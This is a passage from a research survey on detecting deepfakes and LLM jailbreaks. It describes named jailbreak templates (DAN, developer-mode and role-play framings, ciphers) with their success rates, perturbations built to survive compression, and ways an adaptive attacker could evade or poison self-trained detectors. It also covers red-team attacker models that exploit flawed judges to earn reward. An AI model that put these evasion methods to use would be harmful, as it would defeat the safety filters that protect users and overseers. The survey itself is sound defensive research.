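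A dataset of only the newest fakes could also be unrepresentative. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, report that fraudsters favour programs that can swap a face from a single photograph without extra training. One such program, SimSwap, dates from 2020. Pirogov and Artemev have reason to know, since they work for the identity-verification company Sumsub, but they give no figures. Detection varied even among programs of this kind, with a detector called SBI reaching an AUC of 0.955 on SimSwap fakes and 0.759 on fakes from Inswapper.

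### Partial edits

Laboratory videos are usually either real or fake from start to finish, and the fakes usually alter only the face. People who make deepfakes to deceive have no reason to follow that pattern. They can leave most of a real clip alone and change one speaker, an object or the background.

In the 2024 collection, open video detectors were 31 per cent less accurate on clips that mixed real and fake faces, and 17 per cent less accurate on clips with alterations outside the face. Further training reduced the first deficit to 17 per cent, but the second grew to 35 per cent because the training helped much more with other videos. Chandra and colleagues blame the detectors' design. Most are designed on the assumption that a fake clip is fake throughout and that the evidence is in the face, so more training examples alone may not fix the problem.

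Smaller edits can be easier to detect. Yang and colleagues compared four face-swapping programs and found that detectors were most accurate, at 94 per cent, on the one that generates only the face and pastes it into the original frame. Accuracy fell to about 80 per cent on programs that regenerate the face and background together, probably because pasting leaves a seam that a regenerated frame doesn't have.

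Sometimes a detector misses fakes because its threshold is too high, even though its scores separate fakes from genuine images well. BitMind's image detector caught only 41 to 53 per cent of the fakes from four tools that fill in part of a picture, yet its AUC on the same tools was at least 0.98. The partly fake images usually scored higher than genuine ones, but often not high enough to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

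### Unfamiliar languages, subjects and settings

Most laboratory speech datasets are in English, and the voices are often free of background sound. Chandra and colleagues found that, even after further training, audio detectors were 7 per cent less accurate on other languages. Background music had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 18 per cent and raising the false negative rate by 26 per cent. People who make deepfakes commonly add music, and they may weaken the detector by accident when they only want to make a clip more engaging.

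Detection also depends on a video's subject. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes fakes of crime, disasters, war and surveillance footage. These fakes are the most likely to cause harm, but earlier datasets mostly lack them. Two detectors based on vision-language models, which judge partly by whether a scene makes sense, had detection rates 13 to 14 percentage points lower on these subjects than on others, a threefold drop for one of them. Real footage of such events is often blurred and chaotic, so flaws that would look odd in an interview seem normal.

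Yang and colleagues applied three face-swapping programs to studio recordings to measure how lighting, head position and facial expression affect detection. All three detectors they tested were most sensitive to lighting. The accuracy of one, NPR, ranged from 57 to 91 per cent depending on where the light came from, from 68 to 79 per cent across head positions, and from 74 to 79 per cent across expressions. Tests on a dataset filmed under even studio light would miss most of the variation due to lighting.

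### What platforms and users do to a file

Many detectors look for faint, fine-grained patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels. Social platforms compress uploads to save space, and compression discards this kind of detail because viewers don't notice it. The platforms compress the file again each time someone reposts it.

Liu and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of new generators. They measured how six platforms, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X, compress uploaded video, and then simulated chains of reposts. They tested the same detectors on an existing benchmark, their own new videos before compression, and those videos after repeated compression. The table gives the detectors' AUC on each set.

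| Detector | Existing benchmark | New videos, uncompressed | New videos after repeated reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.98 | 0.93 | about 0.52 |
| Skyra-RL | 0.74 | 0.63 | about 0.57 |
| D3 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 | about 0.69 |

WaveRep, which relies on fine pixel patterns, stayed accurate on new generators and subjects, but five rounds of compression reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Skyra-RL, a vision-language detector, lost more accuracy from the change of generators and subjects than from compression. D3 measures how the content changes from frame to frame, which compression barely affects, but it was never very accurate. WaveRep needs training on compressed video and Skyra-RL needs training on newer fakes, but a developer who saw only the last column might conclude that all three detectors had the same problem.

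On the full benchmark of 10,000 videos, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15 per cent of fakes at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine videos. If one video in 1,000 on a platform were fake, 100,000 videos would include 100 fakes. The best of the 18 would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag 999 genuine videos, so only one or two in every hundred flagged videos would be fake.

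This benchmark uses laboratory fakes that researchers processed to resemble circulated ones. They simulated one repost for 40 per cent of the videos and five, ten or twenty for the rest, and the result depends partly on those numbers. A fake that somebody sends directly to a victim might go through only one round of processing.

Genuine footage can also resemble a fake, because phone cameras drift in and out of focus, blur fast movement and add grain in poor light. Liu and colleagues found that D3's false alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine videos with such faults than on other genuine videos. A laboratory set whose genuine videos are all clean would not reveal this problem, even if its fakes were perfectly representative.

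Users also alter files by adding captions and stickers, smoothing skin, or posting a screenshot instead of the original. Yang and colleagues simulated several of these changes. Watermarks cut one detector's accuracy from 99.8 per cent on clean laboratory videos to 66 per cent, and subtitles cut it to 73 per cent. In another test, heavy skin smoothing raised the false negative rate from 27 to 39 per cent. Adding overlays to the training data improved accuracy on social-media fakes by only about 5 per cent, so overlays explain some of the failures but probably not most.

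These experiments belong to a larger dataset, DeepFake-MIX, which the researchers say contains more than 50,000 clips. But their breakdown counts those clips as genuine footage and lists the fakes as about 182,000 frames, some 120,000 of them from social media. All eight detectors did worse on the social-media fakes than on their usual benchmarks. LAA-Net's accuracy fell the most, from 99 to 69 per cent. Training on DeepFake-MIX raised accuracy by about 10 per cent, but that gain can't be credited to any one part of the dataset, which combines 26 generation tools with simulated overlays and real social-media clips.

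### How much of the gap comes from training

A detector can score low on circulated fakes because the fakes are hard to detect or because it was trained badly. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, September 2025), a reply to Chandra and colleagues, showed that poor training explained much of their result for images. The paper revisited one of the simplest methods, which adds a small classifier to a general-purpose vision model. In the original test, this method had learned to label every image fake and scored 63 per cent.

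Castaneda and colleagues used the same division into training and test images but retrained the whole network and searched for better settings. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, raised one model's accuracy from 61 to 84 per cent on the images set aside for tuning. Their best models scored 81 per cent on the test images, close to the 82 per cent reported for the best commercial detector. Always answering "fake" would have scored 61 per cent.

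The two figures are not fully comparable, because Castaneda and colleagues trained on 1,161 images from the same collection as the test, whereas the commercial companies had not seen the test data. The supplement to *Deepfake-Eval-2024* also lists a commercial image detector with 86 per cent accuracy. Some of the "fake" images appear to be ordinary photo edits made without AI. A product built to find traces of AI would classify those as genuine and be scored as wrong, while a model trained on the collection could learn the labellers' criteria.

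BitMind's detector is better evidence that training on other people's fakes can help detect the fakes that circulate online. Without tuning for the 2024 collection, it reached an AUC of 0.915 on images and 0.822 on video, slightly above the best commercial results from 2024. Much of its training data came from participants paid to make fakes that fool detectors, so a large and frequently renewed supply of synthetic attacks seems to help against circulated ones. However, Miyachi and Uys were testing their own company's product, and the April 2026 version had an advantage because it was much newer than the fakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine files, it caught 58 per cent of the fake images and only 24 per cent of the fake videos.

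### What the benchmarks reward

Developers may have trained detectors badly partly because the usual benchmarks gave them no reason to do better. Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, tested this with models trained on ordinary video, images or speech but never trained to recognise fakes. They left each model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal measurements.

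This simple method reached an average AUC of 0.885 on a video benchmark with 31 generators, although all the fakes in its training data came from one generator. The best purpose-built detector reached 0.898. On a face-swap benchmark, the simple method scored 0.797, compared with 0.830 for the best detector and 0.723 or less for the others. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned anything specific about forgery.

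The researchers also asked why some generators were easier to detect than others. They represented each generator's output as a cloud of points in the model's feature space and calculated

Δ = d(real) − d(fake)

Here d(real) is the distance from the generator's cloud to the genuine training examples, and d(fake) is the distance to the nearest group of fakes in the training data. A large Δ means the new fakes lie closer to familiar fakes than to genuine media. Fakes with a larger Δ were generally easier to detect, and for video the rank correlation reached 0.94 at some layers of the model. A generator with a large Δ makes a test set look more varied but adds little new to test. The number of generators in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of its coverage, as is the number of files in a dataset of generated malware.

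The audit covered one main benchmark for each medium and included no circulated fakes, so it doesn't show whether circulated fakes are as easy to separate as the benchmark fakes. If they are, a benchmark that a simple method can solve might still be realistic. The 2024 image results hint that circulated fakes are harder to separate. Castaneda and colleagues found that training only the final layer of a general-purpose model worked worse than retraining the whole model, but they used different models and a small training set.

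### Optimised perturbations and ordinary processing

Researchers have also attacked media detectors with perturbations, which are small pixel changes calculated to make a fake score as genuine. Ordinary compression would destroy many of these. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, designed theirs to survive it by choosing the perturbation δ that minimises

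E[ loss( f( t(x + δ) ), "real" ) ]

Here x is the fake image, f is the detector, t is a randomly chosen simulation of resizing, compression or a screenshot, and E is the average over these simulations. The loss is low when the detector classifies the image as real, so the attack searches for a change that fools the detector on average across the processing a platform might apply. Budhkar and colleagues restricted the change to a band at the top or bottom of the picture, where people often put captions, and to about 6 per cent of the brightness range at each pixel.

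Pirogov and Artemev tried much simpler changes on a set of more than 500,000 face swaps. They compressed the fakes, shrank them to 128 pixels, or sharpened the faces with GPEN, a free program for restoring old photographs. The table compares some of the results. The SBI and MAT rows use SimSwap fakes.

| Change to the fakes | Detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | SBI | 0.955 | 0.386 |
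| Compression | SBI | 0.955 | 0.855 |
| Sharpening | SBI | 0.955 | 0.777 |
| Shrinking | MAT | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| Compression | MAT | 0.797 | 0.881 |
| Sharpening | MAT | 0.797 | 0.763 |
| Perturbation optimised for each image | Budhkar and colleagues' own | 0.996 | 0.705 |
| One perturbation shared by all images | Budhkar and colleagues' own | 0.996 | 0.923 |

Shrinking the picture did more damage to SBI than optimisation did to the detector in the last two rows. SBI's AUC of 0.386 means it usually gave the shrunken fakes lower suspicion scores than genuine photographs. But shrinking slightly helped MAT, so a deceiver who didn't know which detector was in use could make the fakes easier to detect.

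The improvements may be partly an artefact of the test. Pirogov and Artemev compressed only the fakes, and they suggest that for MAT the compression itself became a sign of fakery. On a platform that compresses everything, compression would no longer distinguish the fakes. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by compressing both genuine and fake videos.

The perturbation results need even more caution. Budhkar and colleagues attacked detectors they had trained themselves, with full access to the model, using images from one generator and ten prompts. They report that 78 per cent of the altered fakes passed as real while overall accuracy stayed at 88.5 per cent. Both figures can be right only if fakes made up less than 15 per cent of the test, yet they describe their dataset as balanced. An attacker without access to the detector has to calculate perturbations on other models, and these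 may not transfer to the detector. When Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's detector on perturbations calculated this way, its AUC fell from 0.969 to 0.821 at medium strength and 0.695 at the highest.

None of these studies reports a deceiver using optimised perturbations. Pirogov and Artemev say that fraudsters use downscaling and enhancement to get past checks, but give no numbers. This fits the pattern in phishing, where attackers prefer simple methods that already work. But the lack of reports is only weak evidence that deceivers don't use optimised perturbations. Chandra and colleagues looked for the causes of errors on circulated fakes by checking for traits that people can see or hear, such as music or captions. Many errors had no such explanation, and any caused by a subtle perturbation would be among them.

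For a developer with limited time, ordinary processing is still the more urgent problem because it affects nearly every file on a platform, including those whose makers never thought about detectors.

### How researchers found the circulated fakes

How researchers find fakes strongly affects how hard the fakes are to detect. Some earlier collections relied on posters' own labels. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes one of them, WildRF, whose creators gathered AI images from Reddit, X and Facebook by searching for hashtags such as #midjourney and #aigenerated. People who add these tags aren't trying to deceive anyone. BitMind's detector had an AUC of at least 0.997 on all three parts of WildRF, compared with 0.915 on the images that users had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The 2024 images all show realistic faces, unlike WildRF's, so subject matter may also explain part of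 the gap.

Relying on flagged files biases the sample. People tended to send TrueMedia.org files they couldn't judge themselves, so the 2024 collection is harder to judge than a random sample of fakes. But it lacks fakes that nobody suspected, and it lacks most private messages and fraudulent phone calls, which reached the site only if a recipient uploaded them. Chandra and colleagues also removed images and videos without realistic faces, so the collection would exclude a fake photograph of an explosion with nobody in it.

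The team also dropped files during labelling if they couldn't determine whether they were real or fake. They marked an image as fake if a trustworthy source said so or if it showed at least three typical flaws of AI images, such as malformed hands or waxy skin. This process would have excluded flawless fakes with no traceable source, and detectors might do even worse on fakes of that quality.

For audio without a traceable source, the team labelled a clip fake only if it had an audible sign of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was fake. This was a reasonable way to avoid labelling skilled impersonators as AI, but a voice clone that fooled the commercial detectors could not be labelled fake. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this rule probably inflates those detectors' audio scores.

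The labels also omit the maker's purpose and the program used to make each fake. An obvious AI parody of a politician counts as fake, and a genuine video with a false caption counts as real. Without knowing both the purpose and the program, nobody can use the collection to calculate what share of deceptive deepfakes a laboratory dataset covers.

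## Jailbreaks collected from users and how they change

People who make deceptive deepfakes rarely explain how they did it, but many people who jailbreak chatbots post their prompts online for others to copy. Researchers can therefore collect jailbreaks from forums, and some have recorded real conversations that show which ones people use. Most of the public data dates from 2023 and early 2024, and jailbreaks have kept changing since.

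### Prompts that people share

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way.

Many of these jailbreaks are templates to which the user can add any forbidden question. Shen and colleagues linked prompts with similar text and used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups. They found 131 groups, about 91 per cent of which had fewer than nine prompts. In the most widespread group, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. In other groups, the user claims to have switched on a special developer mode, sets the request in a fictional world, or asks for a second character who always contradicts the first. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*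 (2023) also found that pretending was the most common approach.

The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of the other prompts. Most were close in meaning to ordinary role-play prompts, so a filter that judges by meaning may confuse the two.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts, to avoid detection. One group of jailbreaks spread from Discord to the websites after 109 days and to Reddit after 142. Someone collecting only from public sites would have found those attacks months late.

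### Which jailbreaks people use

Forum posts don't show how often people use the jailbreaks they contain. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) logged about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to be recorded. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The table lists the seven most prominent. A jailbreak counted as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic.

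| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 6 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 5 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6 | 71% |

Do Anything Now had the most users, but Narotica had the most uses because a small group used it repeatedly. As with prompt injections, the proportions depend on what one counts. The success rates were measured with a toxicity classifier, which favours jailbreaks that produce crude or sexual text and could easily label polite instructions for fraud as non-toxic.

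Sexual content made up 88.5 per cent of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. A synthetic set with the same proportions would mostly contain attempts to get erotica, and would be of little use for a filter like Anthropic's. The logs may also understate serious misuse, because someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its conversations. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that many jailbreak to explore the chatbot's limits, entertain themselves or get information it refuses to give.

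### Tactics that generated sets lacked

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compared the tactics in real conversations with those in generated attacks and safety training data. The researchers used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar log. They started with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, and kept the 16,854 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model with light safety training, aiming to exclude plain requests with no jailbreak. They then read about 200 prompts, defined 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 label every prompt and propose further tactics. The table shows the result after they merged similar tactics into clusters.

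| Source | Prompts | Clusters of tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Shared "DAN" templates | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR (generated by a model) | 400 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP (generated by a model) | 398 | 149 | 4.7 |
| HH-RLHF (safety training data) | 500 | 66 | 1.8 |

Real users' large lead, with 5,688 clusters of tactics, is partly due to sample size, because there were about 40 times as many real prompts as generated ones. The shared templates make a fairer comparison. They contained three times as many clusters as PAIR's attacks, from fewer than twice as many prompts, so human jailbreaks are probably more varied. It is hard to say how much more varied, because GPT-4 decided what counted as a separate tactic.

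Earlier work had not systematically documented tactics such as putting a content warning before the harmful text, blaming the model in advance for refusing, and presenting the request as a joke. None of these needs technical skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. It also found that users kept attempting jailbreaks at about the same rate while newer models gave fewer toxic replies.

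### Collections from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence is more limited. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. Psychological attacks, which include role-play, worked better than technical exploits. Expert attackers seem to prefer different methods. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 of 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, used ciphers.

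The security company Bitsight followed jailbreak activity from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that the company found jailbreaks in Telegram channels and direct messages as well as on forums and GitHub, and that users were moving from fixed prompts to obfuscation and to routing requests between models. If the trend is general, collections of public templates will become less representative of current attacks.

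Providers can see attacks that are never posted on a forum. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each. Because the cases were selected, they don't show how common each method is.

A bigger dataset doesn't necessarily cover real attacks better. *SoK* (2025) describes JailbreakDB, which has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. A source can be a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method, so JailbreakDB includes both prompts that people used and prompts that programs generated.

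These collections cover multi-turn persuasion poorly. In these attacks, the user starts with harmless questions and gradually leads the conversation towards the forbidden subject. Forums mainly share templates that users can paste into a single message, and WildTeaming included only single-turn conversations, although 41 per cent of WildChat conversations had more than one turn. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A developer who tested only with collected templates could therefore choose a model that does worse than others against persistent users. But Cisco ran these attacks itself, so the results don't measure how often real users attack this way.

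### How a fixed set ages

A collection of jailbreaks shows what people were using when researchers gathered it. Once a template becomes popular, the model's developer is likely to see it and train against it, and users then alter it or switch to another.

Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks on ChatGPT after OpenAI updated it in November 2023, and 71 per cent of them succeeded on fewer than a tenth of attempts. The most effective ones still worked 47.7 per cent of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 85.7 per cent. The update had apparently made the model resist particular wordings more than the method behind them.

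New kinds of jailbreak also appear. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) had to add categories to an earlier classification to label newer prompts. Tests usually lag behind these changes. *JailMeter* (2026), for example, applies 11 published methods to 60 harmful questions. Such a set can include every type its makers know of and still miss types that users invent later.

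### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks simulate what people might have used and come from only 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted for jailbreaks that worked. Piet and colleagues reconstructed the daily votes from archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half of the draws simulated novices, who pick whatever is popular, by choosing templates in proportion to their net votes. The rest simulated experienced users, who follow trends, by choosing templates in proportion to how fast their votes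 were rising. The researchers then added a different harmful request to each jailbreak.

A small language model was fine-tuned on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts. On a service that received 10,000 jailbreak attempts a day, the number missed each day would have risen from 20 to 550.

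Piet and colleagues used self-training to keep the detector current without paying people to label new prompts. Each week, the existing detector labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers treated these labels as correct and trained a new detector on all the data collected so far. That detector labelled the next week's prompts. Over the whole test period, this reduced the false negative rate from about 4 to 0.3 per cent at the same false positive rate. Retraining with human labels also gave 0.3 per cent.

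Self-training works when attacks change slowly. If this week's jailbreaks resemble last week's, the detector labels most of them correctly, and learning from them prepares it for slightly different ones. If a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, the detector may label it harmless and then learn from its own mistake. Mislabelled files had the same effect in Košťál and Jureček's malware experiment.

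The method also needs a good starting point and frequent updates. The next table gives false negative rates at a threshold that flagged 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts.

| Initial human-labelled data | Retraining | With human labels | With the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Never | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One month | Weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.2% | 2.7% |
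| One week | Monthly | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |

A detector that started with one week of labels and retrained itself every two months did no better than one that never retrained. To save computation, another detector was retrained on only the half of the data it was least sure about, but it missed slightly more jailbreaks than one trained on the first month alone.

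### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, for jailbreaks that look like nothing in the training data. It tests what a suspicious prompt does to a model:

1. A moderation tool checks the chatbot's reply. If the reply is harmful, the prompt goes to the next step.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the harmful request and the surrounding text, which may be a jailbreak. It does this correctly about 95 per cent of the time.
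3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the surrounding text, each asking for a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

The last step checks whether the answers cover different types of harm, because a model sometimes answers the original request instead of the substituted one. Ten different harmful answers show that the text around the request works as a general jailbreak, while ten answers about the same subject would suggest that the prompt was written for a single purpose.

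At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, active monitoring caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, while the self-trained detector caught 99.8 per cent of all jailbreaks. But active monitoring did better than the self-trained detector on jailbreaks made by GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that were absent from the dataset. GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes a model comply. The percentages below are shares of the attacks that drew a harmful reply.

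| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

After training on ten months of human jailbreaks, the detector detected almost none of the attacks produced by either method. Le and colleagues found a similar gap in classifiers trained only on spellings that people had used. Synthetic examples can therefore cover attacks missing from human data, provided that somebody might use those attacks. Piet and colleagues excluded optimised attacks from their main dataset because they considered them less common, resource-intensive and dependent on expertise.

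### What the dataset leaves out

The slow drift that makes self-training work may result partly from how Piet and colleagues built the data. They used each of the 76 templates an average of about 39 times, changing only the harmful request. People who use a jailbreak may also reword it, and votes on one website may not accurately reflect which jailbreaks they choose.

Piet and colleagues also removed 1,036 story-like prompts written to get explicit content, because these don't work with other requests. Removing them makes sense for a study of reusable jailbreaks, but the WildChat figures suggest that much of what users want is sexual role-play. All the jailbreaks are single-turn.

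Most importantly, the researchers assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it. An attacker trying to evade it could write a prompt that works for only one request, which active monitoring would tend to miss, or send many borderline prompts in the hope that the detector would learn the wrong labels through self-training. The 0.3 per cent false negative rate therefore applies to attackers who use popular jailbreaks, and an adaptive attacker could do much better.

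### Generating variants of a new jailbreak

A defender who has seen only one example of a new jailbreak can generate more. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model summarise the strategy of a successful jailbreak and write prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 such attempts for each of six strategies and fine-tuned an input filter on the resulting prompts and harmless ones.

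Attack success rate here is the share of test prompts that drew a harmful answer. After the filter had seen one example of each strategy, the rate fell by 99.6 per cent for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6 per cent for altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher. The success rate averaged 12 per cent across both tests when the filter trained only on the observed examples, and about 1.3 per cent with the full set of variants.

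The six "new" strategies were published methods that the researchers ran themselves, so the test compared synthetic attacks only with other synthetic attacks. The researchers also assumed that a provider can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Peng and colleagues warn that the approach may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the first attacker succeeds before anyone responds.

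*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real traffic. It describes a guardrail, or filter for a model's inputs and outputs, that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. When staff confirm a new jailbreak technique, they supply at least 30 examples of it. Language models derive rewriting rules from these examples and apply them to stored harmful and harmless requests to make about 4,000 training examples. The current guardrail then judges each training example eight times. The system keeps every example on which the guardrail is wrong or uncertain, adds some easy ones, and trains a new version.

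The researchers tested successive versions mainly on customer traffic. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Jailbreak technique | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

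Five earlier updates for other threats had raised the guardrail's score by only 11 points. The update for mathematical symbols, which trained it on examples of that technique, added another 28. Its score on a published attack of the same type also rose, from 71.5 to 92.4, so the guardrail had learned more than the wording its customers used.

For role-play, nearly all the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The original guardrail already caught 97.4 per cent of these attacks, but it also blocked 66.9 per cent of the harmless role-play in the test. The update reduced that second figure to 1.7 per cent. Since jailbreaks closely resemble ordinary role-play, a defender needs synthetic harmless prompts as much as synthetic attacks.

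Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, which included new harmful subjects as well as jailbreaks. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples were weak in that language. Synthetic examples can therefore fail to cover an attack even after the defender has seen it. Like the dataset of Piet and colleagues, the system handles only single-turn attacks.

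An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. But these times are counted from when somebody notices the attack. If a jailbreak circulates privately for 109 days, as one group did on Discord, cutting the response from 90 hours to 16 reduces the total exposure by less than 3 per cent.

Other systems try to find new attacks automatically, with mixed results. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts that look unfamiliar and trains on them, and it reached its best performance after a median of two updates. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, it flagged no prompts about two new harmful subjects, which people had asked about in ordinary language. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers at set intervals, such as weekly or monthly. It keeps up with published research, but it will miss jailbreaks that people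 share only in private until somebody publishes them.

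## How models generate red-team attacks and why their output narrows

A defender can make variants of a new jailbreak only after somebody has noticed it. Automated red-teaming aims to find attacks before anyone uses them, so that developers can train the target model on them. A trained attacker model can produce thousands of working attacks, but many of them are the same trick in different words.

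### What each part of the pipeline leaves out

Each part of the usual pipeline for generating attacks limits which attacks it can find. The pipeline starts with a goal, such as getting an email assistant to leak a password, and a setting, such as an inbox where the attacker can place one message. An attacker model writes the attack, the target model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If the developer is also training the attacker, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, the number that training is meant to raise.

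The attacker won't look for a harm that is missing from its list of goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) point out that most earlier projects had no explicit list. Many used a general content-safety classifier as the judge, so an attacker could earn full reward by eliciting only profanity, even if the classifier also recognised criminal advice. Padmakumar and colleagues wrote out 15 goals for training and kept six others for testing. An attacker can also miss a listed goal. For some of the test goals, the model that wrote the attacker's instructions changed the details so much that no attack met the judge's definition of success.

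The training environment determines which channels the attacker can use. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of its work on an attacker model of that name, explains that each environment specifies what the attacker controls, such as a web page banner or the body of an email. An attacker that practises only on email can't discover that a calendar invitation works better. The attacker's own abilities and the target's weaknesses also limit which attacks it learns. A text-only attacker can't hide instructions in a picture, and an attack that would work on a different model earns no reward if the training target resists it.

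Judges produce both false positives and false negatives, and an attacker in training learns from these errors. In an early experiment on malware, Padmakumar and colleagues used a detector that checked only whether the target's answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described security script, which was enough to earn the reward. The detector also failed to recognise PowerShell and some Python code, so attacks that produced such code counted as failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in an exercise that banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check would treat as a violation.

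### From prompting to trained attackers

The simplest method is to prompt a language model for many attacks and keep those that succeed. Perez and colleagues described this method in 2022. They also used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that were rewarded during training.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, mentions two 2024 methods designed to produce varied attacks. Rainbow Teaming used quality-diversity search, and Beutel and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward for attacks that differed from past attempts.

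A quality-diversity search can keep its attacks in a grid, such as one with attack styles along one side and types of harm along the other. The program takes an attack from the grid, alters it, and keeps the new version if it beats the attack already in its cell. A strong role-play attack can't displace a weaker cipher attack because they belong in different cells. This preserves variety only in the dimensions the developer chose. A style without its own cell has to share one with other styles and compete with them.

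Searches of this kind can also be slow. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search that made 248 attempts at each task. They consider such searches useful for testing a finished model but impractical for generating thousands of training examples. Reinforcement learning spreads the effort over many tasks, since the trained attacker can write attacks for new tasks without a new search.

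### Why one attack takes over

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) writes the basic objective for a trained attacker as

maximise E[R(y)]

Here y is an attack the model writes, R(y) is its reward, and E is the average over everything the model writes. Suppose attack A succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and B and C, which use different strategies, succeed 60 per cent of the time. An attacker that always writes A averages 90 per cent, while one that divides its attempts equally among the three averages 70 per cent. Training therefore favours A, although a target trained only on A may remain vulnerable to B and C. A generator's tendency to settle on a few kinds of output is called mode collapse.

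Many recent attackers train with a method called GRPO, which compares attacks in small groups. The attacker writes, say, 16 attacks for the same goal, and each receives the score

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

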